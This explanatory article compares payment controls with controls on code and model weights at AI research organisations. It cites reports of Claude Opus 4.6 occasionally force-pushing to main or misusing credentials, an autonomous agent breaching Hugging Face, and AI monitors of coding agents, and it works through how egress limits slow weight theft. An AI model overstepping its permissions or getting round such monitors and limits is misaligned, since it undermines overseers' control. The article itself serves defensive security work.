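# Access controls for funds, source code and model weights in AI research organisations

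## What is being protected, and from whom

A research nonprofit with 12 staff that trains small AI models and publishes papers about them might require two people to sign for any large payment, a form of what accountants call segregation of duties. The same organisation might let one engineer change the training code, or copy a finished model to a laptop, without asking anyone.

Both arrangements are forms of access control, the rules and technical measures that determine who may read, change, copy or spend something. Payment rules are old and similar across charities, while rules for code and models are newer, vary widely and are often looser. Whether that looseness is a mistake depends on what the organisation holds and who might want it.

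### Funds, source code and model weights

Funds are the money an organisation can spend, including bank balances, grants and investments. A thief needs no special skill to use them. An AI organisation's cloud accounts are close to money too, because cloud companies rent out computing power and bill for it afterwards. Criminals break into these accounts and resell access to language models. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites research by Google's threat analysts and the security firm Mandiant that put the charges from one form of this fraud at up to $100,000 a day, and the total loss at some organisations at $1 million. A small nonprofit could lose much of a year's budget this way, and a rule requiring two signatures on payments would not prevent it.

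Source code is the human-readable instructions that make up a piece of software. An AI organisation uses it to prepare data and to train, run and test models. A thief who has only the code must still train the model, which takes data, chips and engineers and is expensive for a large model. A study of how to secure model weights by RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A small model costs far less to train, so the code may be most of what a thief needs.

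Stolen code can also show a thief how its owner does things. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that such know-how can be worth more than any single model, because it goes into every later model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. As before, the rival would need to be able to train models, or to sell the method to somebody who can.

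Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with code to run them, make up a working AI model. They represent the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), and training adjusts them repeatedly on examples. The weights are stored in one or more files. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. RAND estimates that a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes up terabytes. Copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so nobody would notice a theft by finding files missing.

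A thief who has only the weights is much closer to a working model than one who has only the code. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and a skilled engineer might infer it from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

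A thief who takes both code and weights avoids even that work and can run the model at once. If the stolen code includes the training code, the thief can also more easily go on training the model for other purposes. Meta withholds the training code for its Llama models, although they are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, and it supplies the code to run them. People can therefore use and adapt Llama, but they do not have Meta's method for training the next one. A thief with the weights of a closed model could also strip out the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a person would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate developer.

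### Some terms from computer security

Access control works like a hotel key card, which opens the guest's own room and the gym but not the manager's office. Permissions on a computer can be finer. The *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists reading, writing, executing, modifying and deleting as separate kinds of access. This separation is useful for model weights because most people who work with a model need to run it but do not need to read the whole file. An organisation can in principle let them run the model without letting them read the file.

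Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised reading or copying, and integrity is protection against unauthorised change. An organisation can lose confidentiality without losing integrity. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models. If the intruder had altered a public model, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded and trusted it.

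Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry covers both people and programs. Programs matter because they act for people and can have more access than those people do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the current example of an AI coding assistant that can search an organisation's entire codebase and may show employees material they don't have permission to see.

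An audit log, such as the visitors' book at a reception desk, records who did what and when. It does not stop anyone from getting in, and it helps afterwards only if the people it records cannot remove their entries and somebody reads it.

### Who might take or damage them

Outside criminals mostly take what they can sell. In October 2026 a financially motivated group broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers for its AI systems and tools. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders took billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. Later that month attackers got in again through a cloud supplier and reached the company's development machines. 林 adds that the breaches also exposed incomplete model weights belonging to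 some customers. Incomplete weights may be of little use to anyone, but even a partial exposure is notable because Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025.

An insider is anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it, including contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Some insiders act from a grievance, for pay or under pressure, and others apply for the job intending to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 methods of stealing AI know-how, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in the target's hiring process. In the 12-person nonprofit, the engineer who can copy the model file is an insider, however trustworthy, and the freelancer who looks after the servers may be one too.

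Competitors want capability without the cost of developing it, and they do not always need the weights to get it. They can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. This requires only a large supply of answers, which a customer can collect through the ordinary service. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with government knowledge. If the accusation is right, competitors and states are not clearly separate threats.

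States are the hardest attackers to keep out. RAND grades attackers in five steps by their resources and puts the most capable governments at the top. Ladish and Heim write in an older essay, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, that protecting a modern AI project from ordinary criminals is difficult and protecting it from a state is extremely difficult. They add that a state may try to steal a model it thinks has military value, even if the model has none.

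Honest staff who make mistakes belong on the list, although they are not adversaries, because other people's attacks so often depend on them. Someone might leave a storage folder open to the public, or explain an unpublished method over dinner at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible each kind of attack would be for each grade of attacker. The experts rated exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems as feasible for every grade, including amateurs, since such attacks rely more on the defender's lapses than on the attacker's skill. Ladish and Heim give the example of the 2020 Twitter hijacking, in which hackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a few employees to get their credentials and then took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

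### Four kinds of organisation

Advice written for the largest AI companies can be a poor fit for a charity. Charities also differ from one another, and it is useful to distinguish them by the assets they hold.

| Kind of organisation | Weights | What else it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory | Its own unreleased frontier weights | Training methods and code; large sums of money |
| External evaluator | Few or none of its own, but privileged access to other people's models | Login credentials; unpublished test results; developers' trust |
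| Nonprofit that trains and publishes its own models | Its own, private until release | Funds; the reliability of the files it publishes |
| Policy or theory institute | None of value | Funds; drafts and private correspondence |

Company laboratories have the most worth stealing. Their best models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are, on average, more capable than models that a thief could download for free. Bengio and colleagues found that protection varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to securing weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

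An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, sometimes before release. How much the evaluator has to protect depends on what kind of access it has. If it sends questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers, a thief who steals its login can use the model for a while but cannot copy the weights. If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator needs protection about as good as the developer's own, because a thief will go after whichever copy is easier to steal. If the weights were stolen from the evaluator, most of the loss would fall on the developer, and perhaps on the public.

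A nonprofit that publishes its models, such as the 12-person nonprofit, needs to keep each model secret only until release. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Before then, the organisation may still decide against release, and a leak would remove that choice because no one can recall every copy from the internet. After release, the nonprofit still needs to protect the model's integrity, so that people who download it get the one the nonprofit made.

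A policy or theory institute, which might study regulation or the mathematics of decision-making, has no model worth copying, so money is the obvious thing to guard. It may also need to guard information, since Ladish and Heim think states could target AI governance researchers believed to have strategic information about systems in development. Many organisations also fit more than one of these descriptions. A policy institute that agrees to test an unreleased model becomes an external evaluator for as long as it has access, and its existing security arrangements may no longer be enough.

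How strictly these organisations should guard code and weights depends on three questions. How much is a stolen model worth, to the thief and to everyone else, compared with stolen money? Do approvals and access limits prevent theft? Which of these controls should a nonprofit adopt, when it may have a dozen staff and nobody whose job is security?

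## How payments are controlled

Suppose the 12-person nonprofit buys an $80,000 server. One person with the bank login could order it, pay for it and enter the payment in the accounts within an hour. A careful organisation spreads the work over six or seven people. Some of them are volunteers or outsiders, and most spend only a few minutes on it.

Payment controls rely on segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal a theft or error. Accountants try to have different people approve a payment, handle the money, record the transaction, and check that record against the bank's.

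### One payment from request to audit

A researcher who wants to buy a server writes a request that names the supplier, the price, the purpose and the grant that will pay for it. The request alone does little to prevent misuse of funds, because a dishonest researcher can write a plausible one. It is useful later, when other people check the invoice against it.

The operations manager makes that comparison and also looks at the signed contract, the delivery note and the money left in the grant's budget. These checks catch an invoice for $88,000 when the agreed price was $80,000, a second invoice for the same server, and an invoice for a server that never arrived. They may also catch an invented supplier. False and inflated invoices are a common way for staff to steal, especially in small organisations. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners,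 such schemes featured in 28% of fraud cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 18% at larger ones.

The manager also checks the supplier's bank details. If the invoice gives a new account number, the manager calls the supplier on the phone number in the contract. Criminals often pose as a supplier and email to announce a change of bank, and anyone who calls the number in that email will reach the criminals.

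Next, the executive director approves the purchase. If it exceeds a limit the board has set, the board's treasurer must approve it too. The approvers consider whether the organisation should buy this server, at this price, from this supplier. One of them may know, for example, that the supplier belongs to the researcher's brother. Their approval is a useful check only if they read the papers before signing.

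The operations manager then enters the payment in the online banking system, and the bank holds it until the treasurer releases it from her own login. This two-person approval prevents the manager from sending $80,000 to himself. The treasurer can also catch a mistyped account number if she compares the screen with the invoice. If she has given the manager her password so that he can release payments while she travels, he can make payments alone, even though the bank still sees two users.

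An outside bookkeeper records the payment in the ledger and charges it to the right grant. Charging the wrong grant could lead the nonprofit to bill one funder for another funder's server. The bookkeeper cannot make payments, and the manager cannot edit the ledger to disguise a theft as rent.

At the end of the month, somebody who neither made nor recorded the payments reconciles the accounts by matching the bank statement against the ledger, line by line. Reconciliation reveals payments missing from the ledger, ledger entries with no payment behind them, and amounts that differ. The statement has to come straight from the bank, since the fraudster had altered electronic documents or files in 28% of ACFE's cases. Reconciliation comes too late to stop a payment, and it would miss an $80,000 payment to a fake supplier if the bookkeeper had recorded it correctly, so only the earlier checks on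 the invoice could catch that payment.

Every month or quarter, the board compares spending with the budget and reviews a list of the largest payments. This is the main check on the executive director, whom staff may be reluctant to question. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when an ordinary employee was.

Finally, an outside accountant audits the year's accounts, tests a sample of payments and asks the bank to confirm the balances. Auditors look for errors large enough to make the accounts misleading, so a clean audit is weak evidence that nobody stole anything. External audits uncovered no more than 3% of ACFE's cases. Those frauds had run for a median of 18 months, compared with eight months for frauds uncovered by reconciliation.

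### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into rules for computer systems. In their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that military computer security dealt mainly with confidentiality, while businesses cared more about integrity. For example, a clerk may be allowed to read the accounts but not to change them at will. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held that October to discuss the paper.

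The model has a few basic parts, and each has a counterpart in the server payment.

| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the $80,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the system must protect | The supplier list, the payment queue, the ledger |
| Unconstrained data item | Data from outside that nobody has yet checked | The supplier's invoice and emails |
| Transformation procedure | A certified procedure, the only permitted way to change protected data | Adding a supplier, releasing a payment, posting a ledger entry |
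| Integrity verification procedure | A test that the protected data are in a valid state | The monthly reconciliation |

Nobody may change protected data except through procedures certified to take it from one valid state to another. Posting the server payment, for example, lowers the recorded bank balance by $80,000 and raises the recorded value of equipment by the same amount, so the books still balance.

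The argument for the model is an induction. If the accounts are valid at the start and every procedure preserves validity, they remain valid after any number of changes. The argument fails if even one person can alter a figure directly in the database.

Payment controls need a valid starting point, which reconciliation provides. *Commercial Security*, a short explanation from Cambridge's computer laboratory, points out that a ledger or stock list describes something real. People can therefore check these records by counting the stock or comparing the money the company holds with the ledger.

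Ordinary computer permissions link a person to a file. Clark and Wilson link three things: a user, a procedure, and the data on which that user may run that procedure. For the server payment, the list would include:

- (operations manager, create payment, {payment queue})
- (treasurer, release payment, {payment queue, bank account})
- (bookkeeper, post entry, {ledger})

The treasurer's entries in the list of permissions do not let her create a payment, so she cannot both create and release one. The computer enforces the list but cannot check whether the list as a whole divides duties properly, so a person has to certify that it does. Clark and Wilson call this division of duties "separation of duty".

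The remaining rules stop users from getting around the list. The system must confirm who each user is, and each procedure must write to a log that users can add to but not alter. Any procedure that accepts outside data, such as an invoice, must either turn it into valid protected data or reject it. Finally, whoever certifies a procedure, or changes the list of who may use it, must not be able to run that procedure. Small offices regularly break this last rule. The operations manager who administers the online banking account can often create a new user, log in as that user and approve his own payment.

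The model cannot stop two people who agree to steal together, because each stays within their permissions. It also relies on the certified procedures continuing to work as they did when they were certified.

### The rules for nonprofits

US nonprofits that spend federal grant money must follow the Uniform Guidance (Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Section 200.303 requires them to establish, document and maintain effective internal controls over each award, however small. It refers organisations to general frameworks and does not prescribe particular controls, such as two signatures. Since October 2024 it has also required reasonable cybersecurity measures to safeguard information.

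Under eCFR's *Audit requirements* (the official online text as of August 2026), an organisation that spends $1,000,000 or more in federal awards in its financial year must have an audit. One that spends less is exempt for that year, though federal officials may still examine its records. Only federal money counts towards the threshold, so a nonprofit with $5 million from private foundations and $200,000 from a federal agency falls below it, although its donors may insist on an audit.

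These rules may change soon. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of Part 200 (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). The proposal would keep the $1,000,000 threshold (Pease Bell, *OMB's 2026 Single Audit and Uniform Guidance Overhaul*). Congress then delayed the rewrite in a short-term funding bill (National Association of Counties, *Congress passes short-term funding bill*, 2026). The delay became law on 2 September and runs to 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026).

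In England and Wales the main guidance is the Charity Commission's *Internal financial controls for charities*, known as CC8. The Commission shortened and updated it for charities that work digitally (Woods, *Charity Commission delivers updated guidance for charities about internal financial controls*, 2023), then added advice on fraud in November 2024. CC8 covers segregation of duties, authorisation, banking and financial reporting (BHP, *Checklist*, 2026). It includes both legal requirements and recommended practice, and trustees can leave out controls that do not suit their charity.

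Trustees should review their controls at least once a year, according to the Charity Commission's *Checklist for reviewing your charity's internal financial controls* (2023). The Commission tells them to base their answers on what actually happens in the charity, not on what they expect to happen. This is good advice, because a review of the written policy alone would not reveal that a treasurer had lent out her password.

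US charities must also disclose some thefts. Most of the larger ones file Form 990 with the tax authorities each year, and anyone can read it. They must say on the form whether they learned during the year of a "significant diversion" of their assets, which includes theft. A diversion is significant if it exceeds the smallest of $250,000, 5% of the year's gross receipts and 5% of total assets. A nonprofit with receipts of $2 million and assets of $1 million would have to disclose and explain a theft of more than $50,000.

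The form also shows how many board members are independent, whether the organisation has written conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, and whether an independent accountant audited its accounts. Tax law does not require most of those policies, so the form mainly lets donors see which organisations lack them. Very small charities can file shorter forms that disclose less.

### When there are too few people

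Some research nonprofits have too few people to fill the roles in the server example. The Foresight Institute, which described its mission as technology education, reported on its 2013 form that it had no employees and three voting board members, two of them independent. It received $761,037 in contributions and grants that year.

Two people are enough to separate the most important payment duties. One prepares payments and keeps the ledger. The other releases payments and reads the bank statement, but cannot create a payment or edit the ledger. Neither can then take money and hide the theft without the other's help. If the organisation has only one employee, a board member can be the second person. The bank should send that board member the statements directly, or give them a read-only login.

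An outside bookkeeper can take over recording payments at modest cost. A nonprofit can also reduce the risk by closing accounts it does not need, giving up paper cheques, and setting low limits on payment cards. It may make sense to let one person buy a $40 cable without approval, since the staff time spent approving it could cost more than the cable.

Holidays also help to expose fraud, because some frauds need daily attention to stay hidden and a colleague who covers for the bookkeeper for two weeks may notice something odd. ACFE found a median loss of $65,000 at organisations that rotated jobs or made staff take holidays, and $128,000 at those that did neither. Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had such a policy.

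These substitutes work only if someone carries out the checks. A volunteer treasurer who releases every payment within a minute of the notification is probably not reading the invoices, and the executive director might reasonably ask her to slow down.

### What fraud figures can and cannot show

ACFE has the largest collection of cases, which it gathers by surveying certified fraud examiners. In 2025 it asked them to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

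Nonprofits accounted for 210 of the cases with loss figures. Their median loss was $69,000, compared with $104,000 for all organisations, and the middle half of their losses fell between $15,000 and $175,000. A few very large thefts pulled the nonprofit average up to $474,000. Across all types of organisation, 56% of victims recovered nothing and 15% recovered the full amount. These low recovery rates are a fairly strong reason to prefer controls that stop a fraudulent payment over controls that detect it later.

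The sample contains no undetected frauds, and it probably overstates the typical loss because each examiner was asked for their largest case. It also cannot show how common fraud is. Fortune (2026) reported that no clear data exist on how common nonprofit fraud is, or on how it compares with fraud in companies and government. Charities may leave many cases unreported out of embarrassment, since a charity that reports a theft risks losing donors.

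The evidence on controls has similar limits. ACFE compared median fraud losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, which did not include segregation of duties or two-person approval. The median loss was $84,000 where managers reviewed accounts and transactions, and $186,000 where they did not. For surprise audits, the figures were $74,000 and $149,000. But organisations that hold surprise audits probably differ from others in many ways, and a control that prevents a fraud entirely leaves no case to count.

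In the examiners' opinion, the main weakness was a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. About half of all cases involved two or more people acting together. The median loss in those cases was $224,000, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone. Splitting duties forces a thief to find an accomplice, who may refuse or report the approach, but it would not have stopped all of those groups. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

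Outsiders also steal through the payment process. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a supplier, colleague or executive, often from a hijacked email account, and persuades someone to send money. CyberScoop reports that victims reported almost $3.05 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, mostly sent by wire transfer. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Alston & Bird puts all reported cybercrime losses that year at more than $20 billion, so business email compromise made up roughly 15%.

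These figures include only losses that victims report, so the true losses are probably higher. The FBI has also begun to count complaints that mention AI. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* reports 22,364 for 2025, with losses of $893 million across several kinds of fraud, including business email compromise.

Segregation of duties helps less against this kind of theft than against theft by a dishonest employee. Honest staff can each do their part and still send $80,000 to a criminal if they all rely on the same false invoice.

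### The Singularity Institute, 2009

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI. In its tax filing, it reported the theft of $118,803 by a contractor in 2009. A prospective donor analysed the filing on the forum LessWrong in *SIAI* (2011). An earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, noted that the theft seemed to have used up the year's surplus.

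A commenter on the draft who knew something about the institute's arrangements said that only that contractor had the relevant access to the accounts. The job required this access, but the controls on it were inadequate. The commenter added that the institute had not recovered most of the money by then. In Clark and Wilson's terms, one user held too many permissions and nobody else regularly ran the verification procedure.

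The institute's later changes fit that diagnosis. It limited full access to the accounts to the president and the chief operating officer. Board members gained online access to monitor the accounts and began to review transactions at their monthly meetings. These measures were cheap and needed no new staff. An audit took longer, and in comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a later response to a critic, the executive director said the institute was still hiring a bookkeeper to get its books ready for an accountant to audit.

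The same discussion shows why thefts like this one may be under-reported. A board member wrote that the board had expected donors to punish it for disclosing the loss, but had disclosed it anyway, partly to be honest with donors and partly because embezzlers tend to move from one nonprofit to another when their thefts are kept quiet. One reader of the 2011 analysis was more worried about the research, and argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so weak control over money should make donors ask what protects the code.

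### Arup, 2024

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) through its Hong Kong office in early 2024. A finance employee received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for secret transactions. The employee suspected fraud at first, but stopped doubting the request after a video call that the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be on. The criminals had faked them all with AI, using existing recordings. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the deception after contacting head office.

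The criminals supplied false data from outside Arup, and an authorised person accepted it as genuine, so they did not need to break into the company's systems or recruit an insider. Clark and Wilson's rule for unconstrained data covers this situation, since it requires a procedure to validate such data or reject it. The employee tried to validate the request, but on a call that the criminals had set up.

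A second approver on the same call would probably have believed it too, so a second approval would have helped only if that person checked the request another way. The better check is to call the chief financial officer on a number the company already holds. This takes a few minutes, and the same method works equally well for confirming a supplier's new bank details. A request for secrecy is a good reason to make the call, because secrecy discourages the employee from consulting anyone who might spot the fraud.

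### Bybit, 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The ether was in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction, each with a separate hardware device, which is a very strict form of two-person approval by the standards of a small nonprofit.

Bybit's staff prepared and viewed their transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used that access to alter the page so that it behaved differently for Bybit's wallet. The signers, including the chief executive, saw what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet and gave the attackers control of it. The hardware devices displayed data about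 the real transaction, but in a form that was hard to read.

Every signature was genuine, but the signers had relied on the same altered page, so adding more signers who looked at that page would have made little difference. The procedure Bybit trusted had also changed since anyone last checked it, and Clark and Wilson's certification rule leaves that possibility open.

A signer can guard against this by reading the transaction on a separate device that runs another company's software, and by refusing to sign any transaction they cannot read. For the $80,000 server, the treasurer can open the bank's app on her own phone and check the payee and account number against details she has confirmed with the supplier herself.

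## How controls on source code and model weights differ from controls on money

An engineer at the 12-person nonprofit who wants to change the training code can face much the same procedure as the operations manager who wants to pay for a server. She proposes the change, and a colleague must read and approve it before it enters the official copy. Model weights are harder to fit into this pattern because the main danger is that someone will copy them, which leaves the original file unchanged.

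### Source code

Most teams keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every past revision of the files. Git calculates an identifier for each revision from its contents and the identifier of the revision before it. If someone edits an old revision, its identifier changes, and so does the identifier of every later revision. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can then see that the histories no longer match.

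A branch is a named line of development within a project. Engineers experiment on their own branches, and the team treats one branch, usually called main, as the official version. The hosting service, such as GitHub, enforces rules on protected branches. The nonprofit might forbid anyone to change main directly, delete it, or "force-push" to it, which means replacing its history. It might also require a second engineer to approve each change.

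The second engineer sees the lines that the change would remove and add. She might notice a mistake in how the code loads data, or a new line that uploads each finished model to a personal storage account. Her job is harder than the treasurer's because the treasurer checks a payee, an amount and an account number, while a code change can run to 2,000 lines, and a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake.

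Git records whatever name and email address an engineer's computer supplies, so one engineer can create a change in another's name. To guard against this, an engineer can sign changes with a private key that only he holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. As with the treasurer's bank password, the protection fails if he lends out the key or a thief copies it.

A build service often turns reviewed code into an installable package before people run it, and someone who controls that step can add something no reviewer saw. Build provenance is a record of which code revision went in, what process ran and which package came out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used specification, grades these records. In its *Security levels*, a package reaches the first build level if a record exists, the second if a hosted build service signs the record,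 and the third if that service is hardened against tampering.

The SLSA specification had levels only for the build until November 2025, when SLSA (2025) released version 1.2. That version added a Source Track for writing, reviewing and managing code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, and each has a rough counterpart in payments.

| Source level | What it requires | Rough counterpart in payments |
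|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system | A ledger |
| 2 | A history that nobody can rewrite, with records of who changed what and when | A ledger with a tamper-resistant log |
| 3 | Automatic enforcement of the organisation's own rules on protected branches | Limits that the bank enforces |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change on a protected branch | Two-person approval |

SLSA requires two-person review only at its highest level, Level 4, which is meant for organisations that want strong guarantees against changes by one person acting alone. Level 2 is meant for organisations of any size. Many charities, by contrast, require two people to approve larger payments before they try anything more elaborate. The difference is partly sensible, because a software team may make dozens of code changes for every payment and can usually undo a bad change by going back to the previous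 revision.

Level 4 requires another trusted member of the team to approve any change that a trusted member wrote, and two trusted members to approve any change from an outsider. The approval covers only the final version, so an engineer cannot get harmless code approved and then add a harmful line without review. It also covers only one destination, so code that two people approved for an experimental branch needs a new review before it moves to main.

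AI agents complicate these rules because they now write much of the code at AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that, in very rare cases, its model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to force-push to a main branch or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. A protected branch would block the force-push but not the unintended use of credentials.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can influence its identity or its code. A simple program that updates third-party software packages might meet that condition. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions probably would not, so its changes would still need human review.

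Human review of everything an agent does is expensive, and Anthropic relies partly on other AI models. For more than 90% of its employees, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands from coding agents. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test on 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks, the supervising model caught 91%. That is a good result, but it applies only to activity the model checks.

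Administrators can also switch off a protected branch's rules, make a change and switch the rules back on. SLSA therefore requires evidence that each rule has applied continuously. If a rule lapses, the organisation can claim the rule's protection only from the next revision made after it is restored. In a small nonprofit the administrator is often the lead engineer, who can then bypass controls in the same way as the operations manager who can create new users on the bank account.

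All of these measures govern who may change code. Rules on reading it are often looser. SLSA allows that an "untrusted person" may be able to read the source, because it is meant to let people trust the code. Open-source projects publish their code, and companies often let all their engineers read theirs. In 2016 Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg of Google wrote that more than 99% of the files in the company's main code repository were visible to all its full-time engineers, with tighter limits on some business-critical algorithms.

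This openness lets engineers find faults in each other's code and avoid rewriting what a colleague has already written. Git also normally gives each engineer a complete copy of the project, including its history. At the 12-person nonprofit, every engineer's laptop probably holds all the code, and an engineer who leaves for a competitor can take it along without doing anything unusual. For an organisation whose training methods are valuable, this may be the largest gap in its controls on code.

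### Model weights

Code review does not work well for weights. A reviewer who compares two versions of a weights file sees billions of slightly different numbers and cannot tell whether someone has improved the model or planted a hidden behaviour in it. An organisation can still protect the file's integrity by recording a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and checking later copies against it. It can also review the training code and data. These measures take fairly little effort, but none of them prevents copying.

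In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger controls to protect the weights of its more dangerous models, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Its February 2026 report lists ten of these controls. They are easiest to understand from the position of an attacker, such as a criminal who emails an engineer a link to a fake login page.

The fake page collects nothing useful, because employees log in with hardware security keys that work only with the genuine site. The criminal might then send the engineer malicious software, but employees' devices run only programs that the company has approved in advance. If he still manages to steal a login token, a piece of data that keeps someone logged in, he cannot use it from his own computer, because systems that hold weights accept only approved company devices. These systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.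 Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, so a stolen token soon expires.

A more skilled attacker might take over the engineer's computer and work from there. Anthropic separates its more sensitive networks from the less sensitive ones, which makes it harder to move between them. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. If the attacker fools that employee too, cloud settings prevent the attacker from saving the weights to storage outside the company, and a limit on outgoing data slows the transfer. A central monitoring system also checks for unusual activity.

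Two-person approval is weaker for source code and model weights than for payments. When the treasurer releases $80,000, she approves one amount to one payee, and the bank sends exactly that. An employee who approves a colleague's access to weights approves the person and the period of access, but not what he does with it, which is why the later controls on storage and data transfer are so important.

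Anthropic designed these protections to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who do not work for a state. It treats "sophisticated insiders" as out of scope, and defines them as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes every employee who could ask a colleague for approval. The approval rule may still deter these employees from stealing the weights, but it is most clearly useful against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

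Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security content, describes the same ten controls and the same exclusions for sophisticated insiders and states. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and did not identify which six. A list of weaknesses would help a thief, but without one outsiders cannot judge how well any particular control works. According to the blog post, the report gives one reason that security is getting harder: Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies.

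### How egress limits work

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, the time needed to copy it out is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

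At 1 megabit per second it is:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

A thief could finish the faster transfer in one evening, before anyone had read an alert. The slower transfer would take three months, so defenders would have time to notice it if someone were monitoring.

The thief can cut the transfer from 93 days to about 46 by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse. If the limit applies to each connection separately, ten connections cut the original 93 days to about nine, so the organisation has to cap the total rate across all connections. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building.

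These limits protect small models much less. The model with 7 billion weights described earlier takes up 14 gigabytes. Copying it out would take under two minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about 31 hours, less than a weekend, at 1 megabit per second. The 12-person nonprofit would need a far lower limit than a frontier laboratory to make copying take the same three months, and its staff would find it hard to work with such a low limit.

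Low limits also restrict the laboratories' own services, because every answer a model gives is outgoing data. Text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so 1 megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens per second. A popular service that produced a million tokens per second would need at least 32 megabits per second for the text alone, and a thief who could use that much capacity would have the terabyte in about three days. The developer can compare the amount of outgoing data with the number of tokens the model has produced, which would expose a thief who added much to the normal traffic, but somebody has to build and maintain that check.

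Slow downloads can delay researchers who study a model by recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it processes text. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer, each token yields 2 megabytes. A passage of 1,000 tokens yields 2 gigabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to download at 1 megabit per second. A researcher could instead analyse the data inside the protected system, if it has the tools she needs.

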